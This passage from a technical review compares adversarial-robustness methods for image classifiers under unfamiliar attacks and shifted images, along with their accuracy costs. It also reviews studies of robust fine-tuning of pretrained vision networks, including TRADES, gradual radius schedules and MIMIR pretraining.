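The other pairs match only roughly. The VR network's scores are those of Dai's WideResNet-28-10, while its partner is the deeper WideResNet-34-10. Li and colleagues trained MMA's partner themselves and don't state its architecture. AS combines two networks, while its partner is a single network that is probably too weak for a fair comparison. AS has an ID robustness of 69.5%, well above the partner's 66.0%, so its robust network must be better than the partner. It is most likely Wang and Pang's WideResNet-70-16,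 which scores 35.8% under threat shift. Compared with that network, AS scores 11 points higher under threat shift and about a point lower on each of the other two robustness tests.

Robustness to new attacks and robustness to new images seem to be separate. HE has the largest effective gain under threat shift but no gain under dataset shift (−0.7). Similarly, adding HE to PGD training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without an attacker only from 77.2% to 77.3%. VR has the smallest effective gain under threat shift but is the only one of the four methods with a clear effective gain under dataset shift.

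Even VR's gain on shifted images is of limited use. VR keeps 57% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 46% for PGD training, but without an attack it classifies only 56.1% of the images correctly, compared with 68.1%. These differences almost cancel, so VR's raw robust accuracy is only 0.3 points higher.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

An effective gain of 16 points is several times larger than any gain from architecture, augmentation or scale, so it deserves some suspicion. Li and colleagues took the settings for their unfamiliar attacks from earlier papers and used them for every CIFAR-10 model, with 40 steps for the perceptual attacks and 100 for ReColor and StAdv. They checked MM5 against AutoAttack only for the l-p norms. For the other four attacks, they report no similar check and no version adapted to any of these defences.

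Most of HE's gain must come from those four attacks. Its average over the six attacks is 18.3 points higher, which makes a total of about 110 points. HE and PGD training score almost the same at 8/255, so they are probably close on the two l-p attacks as well. If so, HE's scores on the other four are about 27 points higher on average.

HE's small outputs could plausibly cause an attack to fail. The cross-entropy gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability. If the cosines for two wrong classes differ by 0.3, then without the scale the more likely class gets only 1.35 times the weight of the other, so the attack pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once. Multiplying the cosines by a scale of 15 doesn't change the network's predictions, but it raises the ratio to 90, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach.

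Pang and colleagues tested this for the l-infinity attack by running PGD on the scaled training loss, including the margin, against the HE version of a WideResNet-34-10.

| Attack | PGD training | HE, usual attack | HE, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 54.0 | 59.4 | 55.3 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.6 | 57.6 | 52.5 |

The adapted attack cut HE's lead from 5–6 points to about 1. The component study is consistent with this result. Under the usual 20-step attack, accuracy was 54.5% with only the feature lengths fixed, 53.9% with only the weight lengths fixed, and 59.0% with both fixed. The outputs are all plain cosines only when both are fixed.

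HE's ID score is reliable, because AutoAttack gives 53.7% for the WideResNet-34-20, within a tenth of a point of OODRobustBench's figure. Its threat-shift score is much less certain. LPA, for example, adds to its loss a penalty for visible change, and that penalty could dominate the search if the classifier's outputs are very small. An easy test would be to multiply the network's outputs by 15 and rerun the four attacks.

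Standard attacks have had trouble with MMA before, and it is one of the two public models that needed a stronger attack than MM5. Its advantage also disappears when the training attack changes. A WideResNet-28-4 that Ding's group trained with MMA against l2 attacks has 66.1% ID robustness and 16.5% robustness under threat shift. A network trained with another l2 method has almost the same ID robustness, 66.5%, but 18.3% under threat shift. If larger margins protected against unfamiliar attacks in general, the l2 version of MMA should also have an advantage.

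It is unclear how the mixture in AS can be more robust than its robust half. The argument about confidence guarantees a correct answer only where the robust network is right by a good margin, so it can't account for the extra robustness. That has to come from the accurate network staying correct where the robust one fails, or from the attack missing a change that defeats both. The first effect could be partly real, since an attacker has to fool two networks with one image. But the mixture is slightly less robust than its likely robust half under the l-infinity attack, and a reversal of 11 points under the unfamiliar attacks needs an explanation.

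The third network makes this harder to judge. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers defeated the detector it is based on, and that such a detector may miss attacks absent from its training. They tested their system with AutoAttack and with adaptive attacks, and converted its output probabilities to logarithms because most attacks are designed for raw scores. But they cite the OODRobustBench result as confirmation of robustness to kinds of attack not used in training, and that result comes from generic attacks rather than adaptive ones.

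The evidence for VR is better, because its gain at the larger l-infinity radius was measured with AutoAttack, which includes a loss that rescaling cannot affect. But VR's lead over PGD training under threat shift shrinks from 8 points in the comparison of WideResNets to 3 on a ResNet-18, where VR scores 31.0% and PGD training 27.9%.

The gains reported for HE, MMA and AS are best treated as upper limits, and the true gains could be much smaller. There is no evidence that the reported gains are false, but in one case an adapted attack removed most of HE's apparent lead.

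### When an attack stops being unfamiliar

The obvious way to make a network resist colour changes or moved pixels is to train it on them. Good results against those attacks then measure ordinary robustness, because the network has already seen them in training. *MultiRobustBench*, by Dai and colleagues, makes this explicit by comparing the attacks available to the trainer with those available to the attacker. Only attacks outside the trainer's set test whether robustness carries over, so there is no such test when the two sets are the same.

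Training can cover attacks that the trainer never ran. For example, every image within a radius of 4/255 also lies within a radius of 8/255, so training at 8/255 covers attacks at 4/255. Dai and colleagues therefore call an attacker unforeseen only if it can reach all the images that the training attack can, plus others.

The next table compares such methods on CIFAR-10, using results from Li and colleagues. The "other attacks" are ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA. The first, sixth and last networks are ResNet-18s and the rest are ResNet-50s.

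| Training | Clean, ID | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | l-p attacks | Other attacks | Threat-shift average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 83.4 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| ReColor | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Perceptual | 71.6 | 28.6 | 16.8 | 33.1 | 48.4 | 43.3 |
| Perceptual with VR | 72.5 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 47.8 |
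| VR, l-infinity | 72.9 | 48.9 | 31.4 | 43.3 | 24.8 | 31.0 |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 30.5 |
| Four attacks, largest loss | 84.0 | 25.6 | 13.1 | 29.8 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| Four attacks, one at random | 85.2 | 22.1 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 12.7 | 18.8 |
| Several attacks with REx | 78.0 | 43.3 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 19.0 | 26.1 |

Training on a single colour or spatial attack gives a network almost no robustness to l-infinity attacks, and its average robustness over the six attacks is lower than that of a network trained with ordinary PGD. Effective robustness can also be misleading for such networks. Li and colleagues give the ReColor network +2.6 under dataset shift, the highest value in their comparison, although it withstands attacks on only 3.4% of the shifted images. The fitted line predicts robustness close to zero for networks this weak, so almost any robustness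 puts them above it.

Perceptual adversarial training does far better. Its training attack limits the perceptual change to an image, measured here with AlexNet's features. PPGD and LPA work under the same kind of limit, so they are not unfamiliar to this network. Dai and colleagues add that the perceptual limit also covers a large part of the other attacks.

Without PPGD and LPA, the perceptual network with VR averages about 50% on the remaining four attacks, based on the published scores. The PGD network could average at most 42% on those four, and only if it failed on every PPGD and LPA image. The perceptual network therefore keeps some real advantage, although it is also the larger network (a ResNet-50). However, its ID robustness is 29%, compared with 49% for the PGD network, and its clean accuracy is 11 points lower.

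How much VR adds to perceptual training depends on the baseline. Dai and colleagues report that it raised robust accuracy from 26.6% to 56.9% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 30.8% under LPA, but they took the baseline figures from the paper that introduced perceptual training. Their figures work out to a gain of 13 points across the four non-l-p attacks, compared with 6.6 points in the OODRobustBench comparison.

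Training on l-infinity, l2, StAdv and ReColor attacks together improves robustness surprisingly little, given that it covers most of the attack types in the test. With the average loss over the four attacks, the network scores 30.5%, less than 3 points above plain PGD training. Using the largest loss instead raises the score on the non-l-p attacks to 30.2% but lowers ID robustness to 25.6%. Two networks trained on combined colour and l-infinity changes did worse, scoring 15.5% and 17.5% under threat shift.

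Worst-case performance is lower than any of these averages. Each of the 16 defences in *MultiRobustBench*, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst.

None of these training methods helps much under dataset shift. The multi-attack networks have effective robustness between −0.8 and 0.0, and perceptual training reaches +1.6 only with low raw robustness.

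### Methods built for corrupted images

Methods designed for new images can still fail under attack. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which uses compressed networks, and PLAT, two leading methods from RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images. Without an attack, both classify more than 80% of the shifted images correctly. But on ordinary images, the l-infinity attack lowers CARD-Deck's accuracy from 96.5% to 1.0% and PLAT's from 94.7% to 0.1%. Both score zero under the unfamiliar attacks.

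Such methods could still be useful in combination with adversarial training. One attempt, shown in the last row of the table above, used REx, a method for making a network do equally well in several environments. It treated each type of attack as a separate environment and penalised differences in loss between them. The resulting network was less robust than one trained with plain PGD, both on ordinary images and under dataset and threat shift. Li and colleagues suggest using different groups of pictures as the environments instead. This seems sensible if the aim is to cope with new pictures, but they did not try it.

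They also tested adversarial contrastive learning, which first trains the network without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. This method scored within a point of ordinary PGD training on all three robustness measures.

### Few tests on large photographs

OODRobustBench compares the four methods only on CIFAR-10, but Pang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with HE, using a form of adversarial training that saves compute by reusing each gradient. Under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255, HE raised robust accuracy from 31.4% to 39.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 38.2% to 45.0% for a widened ResNet-101. These gains are large, but they were measured with ordinary PGD, the attack that overstated HE's lead on CIFAR-10.

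The largest images on which Dai's group tested VR were from ImageNette. With l-infinity training, VR lowered clean accuracy there by only 2.6 points, much less than on CIFAR-10, but classifying ImageNette's ten classes is far easier than classifying ImageNet's thousand. Ding's group tested MMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of these experiments compares a method with PGD training for ConvNeXt, ViT or Swin on full ImageNet, so they provide no good basis for predicting whether the gains against unfamiliar attacks would carry over to that setting.

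The extra computation is also a concern at that scale. VR needs a second search for every image, in addition to the usual attack. AS adds no adversarial training to its robust network, but it runs more than one network for each image it classifies. HE adds the least computation, since it changes only the last layer and the loss.

### The accuracy cost of robust training

Papers on robustness usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, so they don't show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a robust model over an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss in July 2026 for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The accuracy gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary model, so a negative number is a loss. The table gives average gaps in percentage points against three baselines: an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture,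 and the median and best entries on a public leaderboard of ordinary models.

| Dataset and attack | Models | Clean accuracy | Similar architecture | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 87.5 | −7.6 | −11.4 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 91.8 | −3.5 | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 66.6 | −17.5 | −24.3 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 73.1 | −8.5 | −9.5 | −17.9 |

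The comparison by architecture comes closest to isolating the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, which averages 8.5 points on ImageNet. The best-model column also reflects other advantages, above all extra data. CoCa, the best ordinary ImageNet model, has 91.0% accuracy and was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The same 91.0% also appears as the best result without extra data, so Bunzel's filter evidently did not remove CoCa.

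Even the architecture baselines are approximate. For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact network and used a related network's instead, such as a WideResNet-40-8's in place of the much larger WideResNet-70-16's. If only exact matches are counted, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points. Many ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, which probably understates the loss for robust models trained with modern ones. Bunzel also says the gap is negative for every model, although two robust models beat their matched baselines by 0.4 points.

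Robust models sacrifice less clean accuracy than they used to. The average clean accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9%, which is 4.6 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data.

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowers this by 10.1 points, to 85.9%. VR resists unfamiliar attacks better but lowers clean accuracy by a further 13.2 points, to 72.7%.

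Mixed classifiers are at the other extreme. One of them has the smallest loss under l-infinity training, 4.3 points against the best CIFAR-10 model. Bunzel identifies it as MixedNUTS, a later method from Bai and Anderson's group, but its implied clean accuracy of 95.23% is exactly that of AS in OODRobustBench. Such a model loses only 0.1 points against the WideResNet-40-8 baseline, but this comparison understates the loss because much of the model's accuracy comes from a second network that the baseline leaves out.

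## Robust fine-tuning of 40 pretrained models

Many practical tasks have only a few thousand labelled images. The usual approach is fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large dataset and adapting it to the task. Robust fine-tuning uses adversarial training for this step. The warm starts on ImageNet also began from pretrained weights, but their adversarial training used 1.28 million images. With only a few thousand, the result depends much more on the pretrained network.

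### 1,440 configurations on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, published in August 2025 by a research group in Quebec, tests 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million weights. The group fine-tuned each network with two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and three protocols: updating all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for 5 epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs. Running these 240 combinations on six datasets gave 1,440 configurations. Five datasets contain photographs (aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and a mix of objects) and one contains satellite images. The training sets have 1,020 to 6,922 images.

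The group trained every model against a ten-step l-infinity attack at 4/255. They then tested the models on clean images, on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks at the radii Singh and colleagues used, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow at medium severity. They did not attack the corrupted images, so the results cover threat shift and plain accuracy on corrupted images, but not adversarial robustness under dataset shift.

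The attacks were probably also weaker than the standard AutoAttack. According to the appendix, the group cycled through the four attacks from one image to the next, so it seems to have tested each image against only one of them. The robust accuracies would then be higher than under RobustBench's method.

The group ranks configurations in two ways. The sum score is a configuration's total accuracy over all 30 combinations of dataset and test condition. The Borda score is the number of the other 79 configurations it beats on each combination, added up over all 30.

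A ConvNeXt-B pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned in full for 50 epochs with TRADES ranked first by both scores, with a mean accuracy of 66.0%. The best result was 30.4% when only the last layer was trainable, and 25.8% after five epochs of full fine-tuning. The 50-epoch result is more than twice as high as either of these, although the paper describes it as 53% and 61% higher, respectively.

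The short protocol gave each network only 5 to 35 weight updates over five epochs. Batches held about 1,000 images, so one epoch took a single update on the flower dataset and about seven on the car dataset.

### TRADES and ordinary adversarial training

TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training for 34 of the 40 networks in the 50-epoch protocol. The table gives mean accuracies calculated from the published sum scores.

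| Size of network | Networks | Adversarial training | TRADES | Better with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5–10 million weights) | 7 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 5 |
| Medium (25–30 million) | 14 | 29.7 | 37.7 | 11 |
| Large (80–90 million) | 19 | 39.3 | 48.9 | 18 |

The gain grows with size, from 6.5 to 9.6 points. By Borda score, the group found that convolutional and hybrid networks (which combine convolution and attention) benefited most, while attention-based networks did about equally well with either loss.

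Part of the gain may arise because two of the five test conditions in the average involve no attacker, and the group fixed β at 1, a setting that favoured clean accuracy over robustness on CIFAR-10. TRADES also keeps clean images in the loss, which could help a network learn a new task from few images.

The group also recommends switching losses, so that a network pretrained with one robust loss is fine-tuned with the other. The best robustly pretrained configuration had switched losses on five of the six datasets. But all the robust networks in the study were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which was better for most networks anyway. If the choice of loss made no difference, switching would still come out ahead on at least five of the six datasets about 11% of the time.

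### Labels, captions, hidden patches and robust pretraining

ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B are the best pair for comparing kinds of pretraining because both appear with several. The first number in each cell is the mean accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training, and the second is the same measure with TRADES.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 48.0 → 54.7 | 37.7 → 41.7 |
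| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 53.3 → 66.0 | 29.1 → 30.7 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 50.4 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 25.9 |
| CLIP, 2 billion captioned images | 51.4 → 64.7 | 28.5 → 42.8 |
| CLIP, then labels | 32.5 → 48.8 | 19.4 → 50.8 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 45.9 → 55.4 | 25.8 → 30.9 |
| Filling in hidden patches (MAE) | – | 35.5 → 36.4 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | – | 22.1 → 17.8 |

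Pretraining ConvNeXt-B on a larger labelled collection added 11 points with TRADES, and pretraining with captions added nearly as much. In full-scale training on ImageNet, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K made no real difference. A network can presumably learn most of what the larger collection offers from a million training photographs, but not from a few thousand.

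The same larger collection lowered ViT-B's score by 11 points, so it does not help every model. Results also varied across self-supervised pretraining methods. EVA-02 and MAE both train transformers to fill in hidden patches, but EVA-02 reached 58.7% at the base size, compared with 36.4% for the MAE version of ViT-B.

Some of these differences look erratic. Additional training on ImageNet after ImageNet-21K lowered ConvNeXt-B's score by 9 points but raised the smaller ConvNeXt-T's by 5. The same ConvNeXt-T scored 55.0% with TRADES and 29.9% with ordinary adversarial training. Gaps this large suggest some configurations barely learned the task.

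### Robust pretraining when compute is scarce

Networks that had already gone through adversarial training took the top three places by Borda score in both of the protocols that use less compute, but the best of them came only ninth in the 50-epoch protocol. Their lead in those two protocols makes sense, because a network that is already robust has less to learn in a few updates, and training only the last layer can't make non-robust features robust.

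The robust models' lead in mean accuracy was small, however. With only the last layer trainable, a robust DeiT-S scored 30.4%, compared with 27.0% for a non-robust EVA-02. After five epochs of full fine-tuning, a robust ConvNeXt-T scored 25.8%, compared with 24.2% for a non-robust Swin-B.

The Borda score can also rate useless networks highly. In the last-layer protocol, an EfficientNet-B0 with a mean accuracy of 3.3% came ninth out of 80. A network that gives nearly the same answer for every image is right only by chance, but an attack can hardly lower its accuracy. Under attack, it can therefore outrank networks that classify clean images well but then fail completely.

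The group reports that moving to large networks improved Borda scores by only 12% with robust pretraining, compared with 43% with ordinary labelled pretraining. The 12% figure is based on only two large networks. With TRADES, the robust ConvNeXt-B was 6 points better than the robust ConvNeXt-T, but the robust ViT-B was 13 points worse than the much smaller DeiT-S. As a group, the large robust networks had no higher mean accuracy than the medium ones. This is weak evidence of a general limit on robust pretraining, because the ViT-B's poor result accounts for it.

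Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, had made a stronger case for robust pretraining. They compared six ways of fine-tuning a ViT-B and a Swin-B at a radius of 8/255. With ordinary weights, every method that left most of the network frozen stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, and CLIP weights did not help. With robust weights, adversarially training only the last layer gave the best robustness on Caltech256, but not on CIFAR-10, whose images are less like the pretraining images.

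Hua and colleagues therefore train the last layer adversarially first and then fine-tune the rest of the network from there. Across five datasets, this raised average robust accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.9. It requires two rounds of adversarial training, but they can need little compute. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that replacing one-step FGSM with PGD in both rounds added only 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, and took 4.2 times as long.

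### Raising the radius gradually

A later study, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), explains why ordinary weights, and CLIP weights in particular, so often did badly. It followed networks through 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. In normal fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With an attack of 4/255, a Swin-B learned almost nothing for about 10 epochs on Caltech256, 25 when classifying car models and more than 30 when classifying aircraft models. Networks with longer delays ended up worse.

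Their remedy is to begin without an attack and then raise the radius. In epoch t, the training radius is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\ \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\ \varepsilon & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

The attack radius needs to rise gradually during training. When training jumped straight from no attack to the full radius at epoch 12, Swin-B's clean accuracy on cars fell to 1.9% and never recovered.

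The next table averages the published results over five datasets at 4/255, first with a fixed radius and then with the schedule. The test was a ten-step attack with an automatic step size. The group also ran AutoAttack on a few Swin-B networks, and it gave results about a point lower for those trained with the schedule.

| Pretrained network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 37.3 → 67.8 | 17.0 → 20.1 |
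| ViT-B, ImageNet | 37.3 → 71.0 | 16.9 → 22.7 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 56.4 → 79.8 | 32.1 → 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 61.1 → 84.1 | 37.6 → 45.7 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 12.7 → 73.8 | 5.7 → 39.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 24.1 → 80.7 | 14.4 → 49.1 |

The two CLIP networks are the least robust of the six when the radius is fixed, but with the schedule the CLIP ConvNeXt-B is the most robust and the CLIP ViT-B ties with Swin-B. A ranking of pretrained networks under one fine-tuning recipe can therefore be badly wrong under another. Liu and colleagues trained a ViT-B on ImageNet from CLIP weights, and it ended up less robust than one trained from scratch, possibly because of the same problem.

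Robust pretraining still has an advantage under attack. On the three datasets where Ngnawé and colleagues tested it, a ConvNeXt-B from Liu's group averaged 65.8% robust accuracy with a fixed radius, compared with 59.2% for the CLIP version with the schedule. This conflicts with *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, where the robust ConvNeXt-B did worse than several non-robust ones. That study includes accuracy on clean and corrupted images in its average, which favours networks with higher clean accuracy. It also used a different robust network and a longer search for good settings, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

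### Why the ranking differs from ImageNet's

The main result, that convolutional networks often did best, conflicts less than it seems to with the ARES-Bench ranking, in which Swin narrowly led. After the same pretraining, on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet, Swin-B scored 60.2% with TRADES and ConvNeXt-B 56.7%, while their Borda scores were practically equal. ViT-B trailed both, as it did on ImageNet.

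Results differ mainly in the size of the gaps between architectures, especially among smaller networks. With ordinary ImageNet pretraining and TRADES, ConvNeXt-T scored 52.0%, Swin-T 33.3% and ViT-S 30.5%. On ImageNet itself, Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S were about equally robust. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stems scored 49.5% and 50.1% under AutoAttack, effectively a tie on 1,000 images.

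Too little training data probably explains much of this, because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images. When the networks were already robust on ImageNet, the gap between the small models narrowed to 5 points (49.0% for ConvNeXt-T and 44.0% for DeiT-S). The large models do not fit this explanation, since the robust ViT-B was still 24 points behind the robust ConvNeXt-B.

The two studies also differ in tuning. ARES-Bench applied a recipe tuned mostly on Swin-S to its newer architectures. The Quebec group searched for learning rates and weight decay separately for every configuration, which ought to be fairer. But each search had a fixed budget of 140 minutes, so large networks got fewer trials. The group also scored each trial on only a quarter of the validation images, which is 63 pictures for the satellite dataset. Such a noisy search could easily pick bad settings for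 a good network.

The choice of pretrained weights favoured ConvNeXt in the overall ranking. ConvNeXt-B had seven sets of weights and Swin-B had one, and the two best ConvNeXt-B models used kinds of pretraining for which there was no Swin-B. The number of sets does not explain ConvNeXt's lead over ViT-B, however, because ViT-B had eight. In matched pairs, ConvNeXt-B was ahead with every kind of pretraining except CLIP followed by supervised training, where the labelled datasets also differed. It was also 10 points ahead in the CLIP comparison by Ngnawé's group, even with the gradual schedule.

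ViT's low scores probably don't result from averaging over perturbation types. Two of the five conditions are l2 and l1 attacks, under which Singh's ViT-B was more robust than ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, so including them should have raised ViT's average. The average does hide other differences. Accuracy on clean images was closely related to accuracy on corrupted images, but much less closely to robustness under l1 attacks. The overall ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for someone who expects l1 attacks.

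CoAtNet-2, a hybrid network that combines convolution and attention, took second and third place by Borda score. CoaT-tiny, a hybrid in the smallest size class, reached 52.8% with TRADES, more than every version of ViT-B. Hybrids also had the most consistent rankings across the five conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for attention-based networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones.

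### MIMIR

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, a paper they revised in December 2025, add an attacker to MAE pretraining. They hide 75% of the patches and alter the visible ones with a single gradient step that makes the reconstruction worse. An encoder turns the altered patches into features z, and a small decoder tries to rebuild the original, unaltered image. The loss is

$$L=\|x-x_{\mathrm{re}}\|^2+\lambda\,I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

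where x_re is the reconstruction and I is mutual information, a measure of how much the features reveal about the attacked image. After 800 epochs, they discard the decoder, add a classification layer and begin ordinary adversarial training.

The argument for the penalty uses an ordinary classifier F that the attack can fool. If the reconstruction no longer contains the attack, F should give it a different label from the attacked image. With K equally likely classes and p_e as the probability that the two labels differ, Fano's inequality gives

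$$\log_2 K-H_b(p_e)-p_e\log_2(K-1)\;\le\;I(x+\delta,z)$$

where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p_e. Pushing I towards zero therefore pushes p_e towards (K−1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes. But random guessing also gives 0.9. The inequality can't distinguish a cleaned image from a meaningless one, so the reconstruction term has to preserve the content.

Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-S on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a one-step attack, starting from different weights. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 31.4% from random weights, 33.7% after pretraining with labels, 35.6% after MAE pretraining and 37.2% after MIMIR pretraining. Using a stronger training attack and 300 epochs raised the MIMIR result to 46.1%, so the fine-tuning recipe mattered more than the choice between MAE and MIMIR.

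The next table compares the final networks with the best earlier results for the same architectures, from Singh's and Liu's groups. Each network with a convolutional stem has two values, one with the stem also trained with MIMIR and one without.

| Network | Earlier result | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| ViT-B | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1 | 48.1–48.4 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7 | 54.0–55.1 |
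| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| Swin-B | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Swin-L | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Only the plain ViTs clearly benefit from MIMIR. Under an l2 attack with a radius of 2, not used in fine-tuning, MIMIR raised the accuracy of ViT-S from 37.5% to 49.1% and that of ViT-B from 52.1% to 56.7%. Singh's convolutional stem had brought a similar l2 gain for ViT-S. Since combining the stem with MIMIR added little under l-infinity, the two may remedy the same weakness. For the Swins, MIMIR shortens fine-tuning from 300 epochs to 100 or 150 but adds 800 epochs of pretraining.

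MIMIR also raised both ViTs' accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by about 3 points, without an adversarial attack. MIMIR pretraining alone does not make a network robust. After fine-tuning on clean ImageNet images, a ViT-S pretrained with MIMIR had only 0.2% robust accuracy under PGD.

### Adversarial fine-tuning in 2026

In zero-shot classification, CLIP can classify pictures from a dataset it has never trained on by comparing each picture with the class names. Adversarial fine-tuning on one labelled dataset can make CLIP more robust on others too, but it usually replaces CLIP's original loss with a classification loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps the original task of matching images to captions, as AdvXL did, and reports a significant gain in robustness on other datasets and shifted images.

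In this literature, "adversarial" does not always mean that an attacker altered the images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, uses the word for fine-tuning a ViT-B on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures. Training on blur improved accuracy on new blurred pictures but not on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed in either case.
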